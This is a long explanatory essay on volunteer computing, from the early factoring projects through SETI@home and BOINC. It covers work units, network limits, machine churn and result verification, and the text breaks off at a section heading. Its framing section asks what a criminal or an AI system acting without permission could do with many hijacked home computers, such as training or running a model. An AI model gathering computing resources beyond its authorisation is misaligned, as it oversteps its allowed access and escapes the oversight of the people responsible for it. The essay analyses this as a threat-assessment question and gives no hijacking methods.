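# Volunteer computing and what it shows about the usefulness of scattered consumer machines

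## What volunteer computing is, and the question about hijacked computers

Volunteer computing is scientific computing done on home computers and other consumer devices that their owners lend to a research project. The owner installs a program, which downloads a self-contained piece of a large calculation, called a work unit, from the project's server. The program works through it in the background, uploads the result and fetches the next one. The volunteers pay for the machines, electricity and internet connection, while the scientists pay for a few servers and someone to maintain them. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2018) counted about 30 projects and some 700,000 active devices. David Anderson co-founded SETI@home, the project that made volunteer computing famous, and led the team that built BOINC, the software most projects run on.

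### From emailed factoring problems to BOINC

People lent idle computers to mathematics before the practice had a name. In 1988 a research centre of DEC, an American computer maker, began to email pieces of factoring problems to volunteers, who ran them when their machines were idle and sent back the answers. By 1990, according to Stanford University's *A Brief History of the Internet*, the scheme had about 100 users. It preceded the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which is often credited as the first volunteer project. GIMPS looks for prime numbers that are one less than a power of two. GIMPS dates its own start to 1996, as does Beberg (2000), *Geneology of some projects*, a list of approximate dates by a co-founder of a rival project, but PrimePages' *GIMPS* says the programmer George Woltman started it in late 1995. A participant found the search's first new prime in November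 1996, when people still requested work and reported results by email. By October 2024 the search had found eighteen.

The rival project was distributed.net, whose volunteers broke codes. Beberg dates it to May 1997, after attacks between competing teams had ended an earlier effort. On 19 October 1997 its members solved RC5-56, a public encryption challenge set by the security company RSA. Sarmenta (1998), in *Non-Java-Based Volunteer Computing*, reported that as many as 500,000 computers had taken part over 250 days, with an average combined power equal to about 26,000 ordinary PCs. The 500,000 figure is a count of internet addresses and is probably too high, because a dial-up connection could have a new address every evening. Even so, far more than 26,000 computers took part.

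SETI@home opened to the public in May 1999. Its program searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and two million people downloaded it within a year. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, began in October 2000 in Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*. By its own count, it passed a billion billion operations per second in March 2020. Anderson's team started work on BOINC in 2002 so that other scientists could create and run projects on shared software, and the first BOINC project opened in 2004. Anderson recalls in *A brief history of BOINC* that he first called this kind of computing "public-resource computing" and proposed "volunteer computing" around 2005, though Sarmenta was already using that phrase in 1998.

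### What a pool of machines needs besides speed

Computing work is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a machine does each second. (Many writers, including Anderson, write this as FLOPS.) Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) estimate in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* that a graphics card in a typical home computer of 2020 performed 4 to 14 trillion FLOP/s. An exaflop machine performs 10^18 FLOP/s. A card that performs 10 trillion FLOP/s would need almost 28 hours to do what an exaflop machine does in one second.

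Volunteer computing has delivered far less computing power than estimates based on peak speed suggest. Anderson estimated that the world's 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops would provide 6,000 exaflops if each had the peak speed of a current model, a little over 3 trillion FLOP/s. Only 5 to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing join in, and a desktop is available about 60% of the time, but adjusting for both still left hundreds of exaflops. The 700,000 devices actually taking part delivered 0.093 exaflops, or about 130 billion FLOP/s each. That is roughly 4% of the peak he assumed for a current machine, even though volunteers' computers were mostly modern and high-end.

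A pool's theoretical computing power may therefore be many times what it delivers. A particular computation may be able to use even less than the delivered amount, because a FLOP/s figure doesn't account for the memory in each machine, the connections between machines, or how reliably the machines work.

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook. The devices in Anderson's count averaged 11.4 gigabytes. A thousand of them together have more than 11 terabytes, but a work unit that needs 20 gigabytes does not fit on the average one. A graphics card is more limited still, because it does its fast work from its own memory, called VRAM, which Ryabinin and Gusev put at 2 to 12 gigabytes for a typical home card. They calculated that GPT-3, the largest conventional language model when they wrote, takes 300 to 600 gigabytes to store. Holding it would take at least 25 of the 12-gigabyte cards, and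 cards that share a model have to keep sending each other their intermediate results.

How well they can do that depends on the network's bandwidth, which is the amount of data a connection carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before even a short message arrives. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so one gigabyte takes a little over two minutes to send. More bandwidth would shorten that time but would not reduce latency, which Ryabinin and Gusev take to be 20 to 250 milliseconds between home machines. If a calculation needs one exchange per step and each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, it cannot run faster than ten steps per second on any processor. Ryabinin and Gusev estimate that the internet is 100 to 1,000 times slower overall than the connections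 inside a supercomputer.

Home computers are also unreliable. They come and go without warning, which is called churn, as owners switch them off, play games on them, or lose interest and uninstall the program. A machine may also return a wrong answer because its hardware is faulty or its owner is cheating, and the project has no direct way to know which machines to trust. Ryabinin and Gusev expect 5 to 20% of home computers to fail at least once on a normal day. In a pool of 1,000, that means at least 50 to 200 failures a day, or one every 7 to 29 minutes on average. How much these failures matter depends on what happens to the rest of the calculation when one machine drops out.

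### Independent work and coupled work

OSG's *Advance Your Research* (2023), a set of teaching slides from an American network that shares computers among scientists, explains a high-throughput workload using a cake that bakers in India made in January 2020. They hoped it would be the world's longest, and they made it by baking a great many ordinary cakes and joining them end to end. Each baker works alone, so a slow oven delays only one cake, and somebody else can replace a burnt one. By contrast, a hundred more people from across town would not get a piano upstairs any sooner, because the carriers have to move together at the pace of the slowest, and if one lets go everybody stops.

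A high-throughput workload consists of many independent work units, and what matters is how many of them the pool finishes per day. Koch (2026), in *Introduction to High Throughput Computing*, describes it as a list of tasks in no particular order. If someone could shuffle the list without spoiling the result, the work probably suits scattered machines. Scientists with such lists care little about the speed of any one task. *High-Throughput Computing (HTC) and its Requirements*, part of the manual for HTCondor, a program that distributes work in this way, notes that they think in operations per month or per year.

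In RC5-64, a later distributed.net project, volunteers searched for one secret key among 2^64 possibilities. A server can give each computer its own range of keys to try, and the computer needs to report only whether it found the right one. This sends very little data over the network, and the computers don't need to communicate with each other. If one disappears, the server can give its range to another. The trade publication eWeek reported that more than 331,000 volunteers tried 15.8 billion billion keys, about 85% of the possibilities, before an ordinary 450-megahertz PC in Japan found the right one.

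In a tightly coupled workload the parts must exchange data constantly, so each waits for the others. Ordinary training of a large AI model is an example. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips process a batch of data, work out a small improvement to the weights and share it with one another before starting the next batch, and that they may do this several times a second. The list of batches fails Koch's test because each improvement starts from the weights the previous one left. In one common arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model and all of them average their changes after each batch. Ryabinin and Gusev say this often requires a connection faster than hundreds of megabytes per second between all participants, while the home connection they assume carries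 about 12 megabytes per second.

Many computations fall between the key search and the training run. Anderson describes the limits as a matter of degree, saying that donated machines are less suitable for tasks that need extreme amounts of memory or storage, or that move a lot of data for each unit of computing.

### The question

Like volunteer projects, intruders pool home computers, which they infect with software that lets them control the machines remotely. A large number of machines under one such controller is called a botnet. Storm, the best-known botnet of 2007, had between 1 and 10 million PCs. Gutmann (2007), in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, told a cryptography mailing list that criminals now had more hardware than the ten fastest supercomputers combined, and wondered what they would do with it. They had little interest in using it for computation. ABC News'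 *The Internet's Public Enemy Number One* described the millions of network connections as Storm's most valuable resource, since botnet controllers made money by selling services such as sending spam.

Computation has become much more valuable since then, and Gutmann's question has a newer version. What could a criminal, or an AI system acting without permission, do with a very large number of hijacked home computers? The hijacker might try to train an AI model, or to run a finished one to produce output, a different workload called inference.

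The volunteer projects offer the longest record for answering this question. They used the same kinds of devices and home connections that an intruder would find, and those devices also went offline when someone shut the lid. The software also had similar access to an intruder's. Sarmenta warned in 1998 that distributed.net's program ran with its user's full permissions and could read any of that person's files, so volunteers were in effect trusting strangers with something close to a remote login. An ordinary work unit does not depend on the owner's consent, and the security company F-Secure describes trojan horses that installed the distributed.net program on the computers of unsuspecting owners.

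But volunteer computing is a limited guide to what hijacked computers could do, because the volunteers cooperated. They chose to install the program and put up with the heat and the electricity bill, and their computers were better than average. The owner of a hijacked machine would want the intruder gone. The record may also understate how many machines an intruder could gather, because volunteer projects had to persuade people to join. Anderson's 700,000 devices were about one in 3,000 of the world's consumer computers. The projects also chose work that suited their machines, so their successes are little evidence about work that doesn't. For AI training, the evidence has to come from newer experiments, in which groups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have trained models over the internet.

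People tend to have one of two intuitions about the question. One is that a million computers amount to a supercomputer, whoever owns them and wherever they are. Gutmann's figures make this idea appealing. He credited Storm with 1 to 10 petabytes of memory, while BlueGene/L, then the top-ranked supercomputer, had 32 terabytes. Ryabinin and Gusev write that the cluster used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated 250 million dollars, and that the same money would buy 100,000 good desktops with far more raw computing power. In 2026 Anderson told Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, that volunteer computing might one day train large language models and keep companies like OpenAI and Google from having a monopoly on AI.

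The other intuition is that scattered machines are useless for AI. Weimer (2007), replying to Gutmann on the same mailing list, objected that comparing a botnet with a tightly coupled cluster was unfair. Gutmann agreed that Storm would do far worse than a real supercomputer on LINPACK, the linear-algebra test used to rank supercomputers, but he doubted that criminals would care. AI training also depends on linear algebra, and developers have built their systems accordingly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a single large data centre full of tightly interconnected chips as the historical norm. Ryabinin and Gusev concede that conventional training methods cannot use large numbers of home PCs efficiently.

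However, their paper proposed a method that could, and others have followed. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet is probably feasible even at the scale of the leading models, though the largest such runs so far had used about a thousandth as much computing. The pessimistic view also tends to leave out inference, in which a finished model answers users' questions. One user's question does not usually depend on another's, so inference looks more like the key search, at least until the model is too big for the memory of a single home computer.

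## SETI@home and the division of telescope data into independent jobs

SETI@home had a harder job than the code-breaking projects, which sent out little more than ranges of keys. The team had to send each volunteer's computer a piece of a radio recording and later combine billions of results.

### From the telescope to the work unit

The recordings came from the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, whose dish was 305 metres across. SETI@home's recorder ran while other astronomers used the telescope to map hydrogen or look for pulsars, so it recorded whatever part of the sky they had chosen. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that, from 2006, captured 14 streams at once, two from each of the receiver's seven beams. Each stream covered a band 2.5 megahertz wide around 1.42 gigahertz, close to the frequency at which hydrogen emits radio waves, which the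 team thought another civilisation might choose for a beacon. The recorder took 2.5 million 2-bit samples per second from each stream and wrote them to disks that the team shipped to Berkeley.

A program called the splitter divided each of the 14 streams of telescope data into 256 narrow frequency bands, then cut each band into pieces 107 seconds long. Each piece was a work unit, so 107 seconds of observing produced 3,584 of them. Each work unit had a header giving the time, the frequency and where the telescope was pointing.

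Cutting the recording by time could have split a signal between two pieces. A point in the sky usually took about 13 seconds to cross a beam, so the splitter made consecutive pieces overlap by about 20 seconds. Any signal lasting the whole crossing then fell entirely inside at least one piece. The overlap meant that nearly a fifth of each work unit repeated the one before it, but it let each home computer analyze its work unit without anything from another computer.

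A work unit had 1,048,576 samples. The project at first sent them at 2 bits each and later at 4, which made the later units about half a megabyte. It usually sent them in a text format. Such formats typically add a third to the size, which would make the download about 0.7 megabytes.

### The search on the home computer

The program looked mainly for signals concentrated in a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. Such a signal would drift in frequency because of the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. The Earth's rotation alone can shift a steady signal by 0.16 hertz every second, which carries it out of a 1-hertz channel in about six seconds. Astronomers can correct for the Earth's motion, but they don't know how a transmitter on a distant planet would be moving.

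The program worked through as many as 123,000 drift rates, from minus 100 to plus 100 hertz per second, and adjusted the recording to cancel each one. It then applied Fourier transforms, which convert a stretch of recording into the amount of power at each frequency. A longer stretch separates frequencies more finely but blurs short pulses, so the program used 15 lengths. The longest was 13.4 seconds, which distinguishes frequencies 0.075 hertz apart, and the shortest was under a thousandth of a second.

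The program searched the output for five patterns. The simplest was a spike, a single strong reading at one frequency. The others were a rise and fall in power that matched a source passing through the beam, regular pulses, groups of three evenly spaced pulses, and a signal followed by a delayed copy of itself.

The computer sent back a short list of these detections. When nothing had passed the threshold, it still returned the best example of each pattern so the team could check that the program was working. If it found more than 30 detections, or more than 8 spikes, it stopped and returned what it had, because a work unit with that many almost always contained strong interference. Work units averaged about six detections each over the project.

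### Operations per byte

The amount of computing for each byte sent largely determines whether a slow connection matters. A common estimate is that a Fourier transform of N samples takes 5N log₂ N operations. The longest transform in SETI@home used 131,072 samples, so it took about 11 million operations. Eight of those stretches fit in a work unit, and the program repeated them for up to 123,000 drift rates:

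11.1 million × 8 × 123,000 ≈ 11 trillion operations

Dividing by 0.7 million bytes gives about 16 million operations per byte downloaded. The real figure was higher, because this estimate leaves out the 14 shorter transforms and the search for regular pulses, which took about half of the computing in a typical work unit.

The running times lead to the same conclusion. Korpela and colleagues report that the Windows version for ordinary processors took a median of 8,229 seconds (about 2 hours and 17 minutes) per work unit. At full speed, a 56-kilobit dial-up modem would download 0.7 megabytes in 100 seconds, so one modem could have kept about 80 processors busy. The most-used version for graphics cards took 548 seconds, so the same modem could have supplied about five cards. Latency hardly mattered either, since the computer needed only one download at the start and one upload at the end.

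An internet connection could keep up even with much faster hardware. A graphics card running at a full 10 trillion FLOP/s would process about 0.6 megabytes of recording per second, which a 5-megabit-per-second connection could supply.

The ratio of computation to data was so high partly by design. The team could record and distribute only a narrow band of frequencies, so they used the volunteers' computing power to search that band very thoroughly. SERENDIP VI, a conventional instrument that used the same receiver at Arecibo, covered 280 megahertz, more than 100 times as much as SETI@home. But SETI@home could detect steady signals about eight times fainter, as well as signals whose frequency drifted much faster. Home connections were fast enough for this search, but they limited what other computations the team could have chosen.

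The project's own internet connection was a bigger problem, because all the work units left from one place and filled the research centre's 100-megabit line. The team rented a commercial line ten times faster. It started with three desktop computers as servers, which the traffic quickly overwhelmed, and ended with about 20 dedicated machines.

### How much computing the volunteers delivered

Two million people joined SETI@home in its first year. The founders had hoped for a few tens of thousands, according to Techno-Science's *Extraterrestrial life*. Korpela and colleagues put the peak at about one million active participants. Numbers fell once the press lost interest. To keep people involved, the organizers published rankings of the volunteers and teams that contributed the most computing, and some volunteers bought computers with several graphics cards just to run SETI@home.

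Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active SETI@home computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but their combined speed rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion FLOP/s, making the average computer's contribution about 15 times as large. Processors had improved, and from about 2010 the program could also use graphics cards, which eventually did 86% of the computing on Windows machines. Even so, the average in 2020 was only about 4 billion FLOP/s per computer, far below the theoretical peak of a single home graphics card.

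These figures are less certain than they look. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) put the project's actual performance at 3.5 quadrillion FLOP/s, nearly six times the highest speed in the later paper. Korpela and colleagues give a project total of roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, but a pool running at 600 trillion FLOP/s for all 21 years would have performed only about 4 × 10²³. The operations-per-byte estimate above avoids this problem because it uses neither the total nor the pool's speed.

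### Bringing the detections together

By the time the volunteers' part of the project ended in 2020, their home computers had processed about 2 billion work units and returned 12 billion detections, most of them noise or interference from sources such as radar, television transmitters and mobile phones. In *SETI@home*, a companion paper with the same main title, Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) explain how they searched these detections for anything that might have come from space.

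A home computer could not separate interference from possible transmissions, because it had only 107 seconds of one narrow band from one beam. Interference from the ground tends to reach the receiver wherever the telescope is pointing, so the team could recognise it by finding similar detections from widely separated parts of the sky. They compared detections over timescales ranging from fractions of a second to the full 14 years of recordings from the seven-beam receiver. A signal from a real transmitter should reappear only when the telescope returned to the same spot, perhaps years later. By then the motion of the transmitter's planet might have shifted the signal's frequency by as much as 308 kilohertz, more than 30 times the width of the bands the splitter had cut. The evidence for one transmitter could therefore be spread across dozens of work units that different volunteers' computers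 had processed years apart.

The team removed interference with a program that took about 15 hours on a machine with 56 processors. It then used Atlas, a computing cluster at the Albert Einstein Institute in Hanover, to find groups of detections that could share a source and to score how unlikely each group was to arise by chance. Once the detections were in one place and in the right order, this work could also be split into independent jobs. The team divided the sky into about 250,000 jobs averaging 1,120 seconds each, which 2,000 processors could finish in 1.6 days.

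The ranking jobs add up to about nine years of work for one processor, compared with about 480,000 years for the volunteers' 2 billion work units. The second figure assumes that each unit took the median processor time for the ordinary Windows version.

### Why the second stage took years

The team spent about ten years on the second stage, according to Lake County News' *For 21 years enthusiasts used their home computers to search for ET*, a reprint of a Berkeley announcement. An early version of the software took years to complete one run, largely because it had to fetch detections from a slow database. This was too long for the team to test and improve its method. In 2016 the team began a redesign that copied the detections into sorted files, aiming to complete a run in about a day.

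The SETI@home team then had to work out what interference looked like. They ran the filters, looked at the highest-ranked groups, wrote a filter for any kind of interference that had slipped through, and ran everything again. Anderson told KTVU in *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals* that nobody had done anything like this before and that some of the first algorithms worked badly.

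A filter that is too strict could also throw away a real signal. The team tested for this by adding artificial detections that imitated transmitters of various strengths and checking whether the software kept them and ranked them highly. In the final test of 3,000 imitation transmitters, the software found at least 80% of those above a certain strength, which depended on the type of signal. These tests covered only continuous signals, so the team knows much less about how well the software would have found pulsed ones.

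The software produced about 20 million groups. People had to judge the best ones by eye, and they got through about 1,000, from which they picked roughly 200 to observe again. They could not return to the Arecibo telescope, which had collapsed in December 2020. The only other telescope sensitive enough was FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, where they obtained 23 hours of observing time, enough for 92 candidates at about 15 minutes each.

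Anderson and colleagues write that they began these observations on 24 September 2022 and had covered 80 candidates by their 2025 paper. Press reports round the number of candidates to 100 and describe less progress. According to Berkeley's January 2026 announcement, the observations had been under way since July and the team had not yet analysed the data. KTVU reported that the team had observed half the candidates without a hit. None of these accounts reports a confirmed signal, and Anderson doesn't expect one.

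### What the team would do differently

Some of the team's proposed changes would give the home computers more to do. A work unit could include all seven beams, so the home computer could compare them and reject some interference before sending results back. This would also let the program report weaker signals, since a faint detection in one beam might match one in the next beam. Home connections and disks have improved so much since 1999 that Anderson and colleagues think a new survey could cover 10 or 100 times the range of frequencies.

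Korpela and colleagues would also change the rule that made the program stop analyzing busy work units. The program may have stopped before trying the drift rate that best fitted a deliberate beacon, and the team could then have mistaken a very strong signal from space for interference. They would have the program always complete the most important drift rates.

Anderson and colleagues say perhaps the most important lesson is about the telescope. SETI@home was most sensitive to signals less than 0.1 hertz wide, but it reached that sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky it could observe, because the telescope was usually moving too fast. More volunteers would not have helped, because computing cannot recover observations the telescope never made. Observing each of the 15 million spots of sky for 13.4 seconds would take one beam 6.4 years. The FAST telescope, which has 19 beams, could in principle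 do it in about four months.

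## BOINC and the problem of unreliable, mixed machines

With SETI@home's original software, every volunteer had to install a new version of the program whenever the team changed its analysis. In 2005, according to Korpela and colleagues, the project moved to BOINC, which updates the scientific program automatically. BOINC also lets one computer work for several projects. To serve any science project that wanted to use it, BOINC had to handle computers that differ in almost every respect, go offline without warning and sometimes return wrong answers.

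### From request to result

The BOINC client, the program on the volunteer's computer, keeps a queue of work units. When the queue falls below a lower limit, measured in expected running time, the client contacts a project's server and asks for enough work to reach an upper limit. The queue keeps the processor busy if the internet connection fails, and fetching several work units at once reduces the load on the server. The client always starts the exchange, as a web browser does, so it works behind home firewalls that block incoming connections.

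The request lists the computer's operating system, processor, memory, free disk space and graphics cards, along with the fraction of time each processor is available and the amount of work already waiting. The server then searches a list of roughly a thousand work units ready to send. It skips any that the computer cannot run or probably couldn't finish by the deadline, and it never gives one volunteer two copies of the same work unit. It gives some priority to work units it skipped for earlier computers, perhaps because those units need a lot of memory. Anderson reports that one server machine can send out hundreds of work units per second this way.

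The server predicts a work unit's running time by dividing its estimated number of operations by the speed the computer has previously achieved with that program. It then allows for the hours when the computer is off. The same work unit might take five minutes on a desktop with a fast graphics card and a week on a phone. Anderson recommends work units that take about an hour, so BOINC lets projects make them in several sizes and sends the larger ones to faster machines.

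The client runs the scientific program at the lowest priority, so the volunteer's own programs go first. Graphics-card work is an exception because it runs poorly at low priority. Anderson admits that it can make a film stutter when BOINC wrongly treats the computer playing it as idle. Every few minutes the client signals the program to write a checkpoint, a file recording its progress. The program can resume from this file after the computer has been shut down. The checkpoint is stored only on the volunteer's machine, though, so unfinished work is usually lost when a computer leaves the project for good.

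When the program finishes, the client uploads the output and the server checks it. If nothing has arrived by the deadline, the server treats the work as lost and sends out another copy. Every work unit is likely to get finished eventually, but some may take weeks. Suppose a project sends out 1,000 work units with a two-week deadline, and 5% never come back. The server reissues 50 after two weeks, and two or three of those again after four weeks. The last results arrive more than four weeks after the start, even if each took only an hour to compute. Anderson says a deadline of a few weeks may suit projects where only throughput matters. BOINC had no direct support for work units that depend on each other's results.

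BOINC also gives volunteers more protection than distributed.net's early program, which ran with its user's full permissions. On Windows and Mac computers, the installer creates a restricted account that cannot read or change the owner's files. Projects must also sign their programs with a digital key, which Anderson recommends they keep on a computer that never connects to a network. That way, an intruder who breaks into a project's server cannot use it to send malware to volunteers.

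### Why SETI@home needed 86 versions

A program compiled for a Windows PC will not run on an Android phone, and one written for Nvidia graphics cards may not run on AMD's. BOINC therefore treats a scientific program as one application with separate app versions, each built for a particular kind of computer. Scientists submit jobs to the application, and the server picks the app version once it knows which computer will run the job.

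SETI@home had only two applications but 86 app versions, covering nine platforms. A platform is usually a combination of a processor type and an operating system, such as Windows on a 64-bit Intel processor. Two computers on the same platform may have different graphics cards and driver software, so SETI@home also had 34 plan classes. A plan class is a small function that uses a computer's description to determine whether a version can run there, how much of the processor and graphics card it will use, and the peak speed of those parts. For example, it might require certain card models and a minimum driver version. If several versions can run, the server sends the one with the highest predicted speed.

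Volunteers wrote some of these versions for SETI@home. BOINC lets volunteers compile their own if a project publishes its source code, and SETI@home later adopted many that its volunteers had made for various graphics cards and processor features. Few projects have that kind of help. *Web-based volunteer distributed computing for handling time-critical urgent workloads* (2022) notes that a number of projects supported only Nvidia cards because they lacked the resources to support AMD's as well. A volunteer's fast AMD card would add to the pool's theoretical speed, but those projects could not use it.

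### Checking answers from strangers

Some calculations produce results that can be checked directly. A physical simulation should conserve energy, for example, so a result that doesn't is wrong. For other calculations, BOINC offers replication. The server sends the same work unit to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their results match. If they don't, it sends out a third copy and keeps sending copies until enough results match or it reaches a limit.

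Replication can fail when nearly every work unit has the same answer. In a search for prime numbers, cheats who want credit in the public rankings could return "not prime" every time without doing any work, and they would usually be right. Anderson's remedy is to have the program also return intermediate results, which a cheat could not guess.

Computers can also return different results when nobody is cheating. A computer stores a fractional number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but processors and mathematical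 libraries differ in how they order and round their operations.

In many calculations these differences stay small, and the project can accept two results that match within a set tolerance. But in a simulation of moving molecules, a difference in the last digit may grow until two valid results look nothing alike. For this kind of work BOINC has homogeneous redundancy, which sends the copies only to computers similar enough to produce identical results, so the server can compare them digit by digit. The coarser setting groups computers by operating system and processor maker, and the finer one also uses the processor model. The restriction leaves fewer computers eligible for the second copy, and two similar machines might share a fault that makes both return the same wrong result.

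Plain replication at least halves the distinct work a pool can do. If a fraction e of results are wrong and wrong results never match each other, the server needs 2 / (1 − e) copies on average to get two correct ones. If 2% are wrong, that is about 2.04 copies per work unit, so a pool with a raw speed of one petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) does about 0.49 petaflops of distinct work.

Adaptive replication recovers most of this loss by checking reliable computers less often. The server counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed comparison. Once that count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of the computer's work, and the probability of duplication falls towards zero as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each app version because some computers are reliable when using their processors but not their graphics cards.

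The saving depends on how long a computer stays. As an illustration, suppose the server duplicates a computer's first 10 work units and 5% of those after that:

| Work units given to the computer | Expected duplicates | Copies per work unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 59.5 | 1.06 |

If each work unit takes an hour, a computer available 60% of the time finishes about 100 a week, so even machines that stay for only a few weeks would need little checking. If each unit were run an average of 1.06 times, the same one-petaflop pool would do about 0.94 petaflops of distinct work.

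A cheat could return honest results until the server trusted the machine, then start making them up. With a 5% chance of each result being checked, the cheat would have about a 50% chance of being caught within 14 fake results, and the machine would then have to rebuild its record. But the project would already have accepted the earlier fakes. Anderson argues that adaptive replication can keep the rate of accepted errors low even when some volunteers are malicious. A low error rate is good enough for a survey with billions of separate results, but the remaining errors could be a more serious problem where later steps build on earlier ones.

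### How often the computers were available

Anderson's estimate that desktops are available about 60% of the time agrees with earlier measurements. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak examined 331,785 computers that were running SETI@home in February 2006. On average, BOINC was running 81% of the time, was allowed to compute for 84% of that time, and then got about 90% of the processor time. Multiplying the three gives 61%.

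These owners were unusually willing to share their computers. By default BOINC stopped when someone was using the computer, but 72% of volunteers let it keep running. Only 3% limited it to certain hours of the day.

A computer that is free 60% of the time on average could be free every night or for a few minutes at a time. In *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues recorded when the processors of about 230,000 SETI@home computers were free between April 2007 and January 2009. The records contain 102 million uninterrupted stretches of availability and about 57,800 years of processor time. If the processors were available for all of that time, the average stretch lasted about five hours.

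Most stretches were much shorter than the average. Javadi and colleagues studied the 21% of tested computers whose availability was statistically random. On these machines, the longest 20% of stretches held about 90% of the available time, so they averaged about 36 times the length of the others. Hour-long work units with checkpoints can use nearly all of this time. A calculation that needs the same thousand computers to be free at once would be much harder to run. A project could not simply wait for the evening, because the same group had earlier found that only about 6% of computers followed a repeating daily cycle.

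*Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) also found mostly short sessions in IPFS, a network whose members store and share files. Computers stayed reachable for less than eight hours in about 88% of sessions, and for more than a day in only 2.5%. However, IPFS members have different reasons for staying online than BOINC volunteers, and a reachable computer does not necessarily have a free processor.

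### How long they stayed

Computers also leave permanently. Anderson and Fedak found an average of 91 days between a computer's first and last contact with SETI@home. This average understates how long computers stayed because it leaves out those still active and because resetting the BOINC client made an old computer look like a new one.

Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, had a longer record, covering 2.7 million computers that took part in SETI@home between January 2006 and September 2010. They fitted the lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, in which the fraction of computers still present after time t is

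exp(−(t / 135)^0.58)

Because the exponent 0.58 is below 1, a computer becomes less likely to leave the longer it has stayed. The paper gives no unit for the 135, but days fit the other figures. The formula then gives an average lifetime of about 213 days. The number of active computers stayed between roughly 300,000 and 350,000, so about 2.4 million arrived over 56 months, or 1,400 a day. For a steady pool of 325,000, that implies an average stay of about 230 days.

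On this reading, 20% of new computers left within 10 days and half within 72 days, while 17% stayed for more than a year. This hardly affects hour-long work units but is a serious problem for long ones. Anderson and Fedak mention Climateprediction.net, whose climate simulations took several months of processor time on a typical computer. More than half of new computers would leave before finishing a work unit that took 90 days. BOINC therefore lets programs upload finished parts of their output early, so the project still has those parts if the computer leaves.

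Heien and colleagues also found that newer and better-equipped computers tended to have shorter lifetimes, but they could not identify why. The study's method may partly explain this, since a computer that joined in early 2010 had been present for less than a year when the study ended that September.

### From hardware to delivered computing

Anderson and Fedak calculated the losses step by step, multiplying the measured speed of all the processors by the average value of each factor that reduced it.

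| SETI@home, February 2006 | Share kept | Trillion FLOP/s remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Measured processor speed | | 535 |
| Processor time not taken by other programs | 0.899 | 481 |
| Time BOINC is running | 0.81 | 390 |
| Time BOINC has permission to compute | 0.84 | 327 |
| Share not given to other BOINC projects | 0.917 | 300 |
| Sending every work unit to two computers | 0.5 | 150 |

Replication caused the largest single loss. The paper's conclusion gives a sustained rate of 95.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 18% of the processors' measured speed. This is the rate the project could have achieved, which was probably higher than the rate it did achieve. It is close to the 100 trillion FLOP/s that Korpela and colleagues report for 2006.

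By late 2018 graphics cards had made the gap much wider. The 700,000 devices in Anderson's count had 4 million processor cores and 560,000 graphics cards. Together they delivered 93 petaflops, about 4% of the peak speed of the same number of current models.

His other figures show that most of the shortfall was in the graphics cards. The ordinary processors averaged 16.5 billion FLOP/s per device on BOINC's benchmark, so all of them running constantly would have supplied about 12 petaflops. In that case, the graphics cards supplied the other 81 petaflops, or about 145 billion FLOP/s per card. Even if they supplied all 93 petaflops, they averaged only 166 billion FLOP/s each.

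Availability explains a small part of this. A card with a peak of 3 trillion FLOP/s that is available 60% of the time could still average 1.8 trillion. Many volunteers had older or cheaper cards than a current model, and not every project had a program that could use them. The programs also ran well below peak speed. A graphics card's peak is the manufacturer's estimate, based on the number of cores and their speed, and it assumes that every core is always busy. Anderson notes that real programs typically reach a much smaller share of peak speed on graphics cards than on processors. The 2006 study started from speeds that BOINC had measured with a benchmark, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the 2018 one.

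The 93-petaflop figure may also overstate the useful work. BOINC measures output in credit, the points it awards to volunteers, and the code for its statistics page converts credit to petaflops by dividing each day's total by 200 million. A day's work at one billion FLOP/s is therefore worth 200 credits. Anderson's paper gives the value as one credit, but the pool's output would then have been 200 times larger, and the average device would have run at several times its peak speed. For many programs, BOINC calculates credit from running time and peak speed, then adjusts it to match the most efficient version of the program. If even that version runs at half of peak speed, volunteers get credit for about twice the operations their computers performed. BOINC also gives credit for both copies of a duplicated work unit, although the project gets only one answer from them.

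The gap between the 2018 pool and Anderson's estimate of its potential is larger still. After allowing for participation and availability, he estimated 180 to 360 exaflops, and the pool delivered 1/1,900 to 1/3,900 of that. Most of the difference was in how many people took part. Anderson assumed 100 to 200 million computers, 140 to 290 times as many as took part, while each device delivered about 1/14 of what he assumed.

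The potential figure is better read as an upper limit than a forecast, because Anderson applied the participation rate to all 2 billion computers, while the studies behind it concerned people who had already heard of volunteer computing. He also assumed every computer was as fast as a current model. The actual pool included computers outside the home. In 2006, among the computers whose owners had stated a location, 74% were at home, 21% at work and 5% at school. One volunteer had 2,987 computers and another had 1,783.

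### What a petaflop costs

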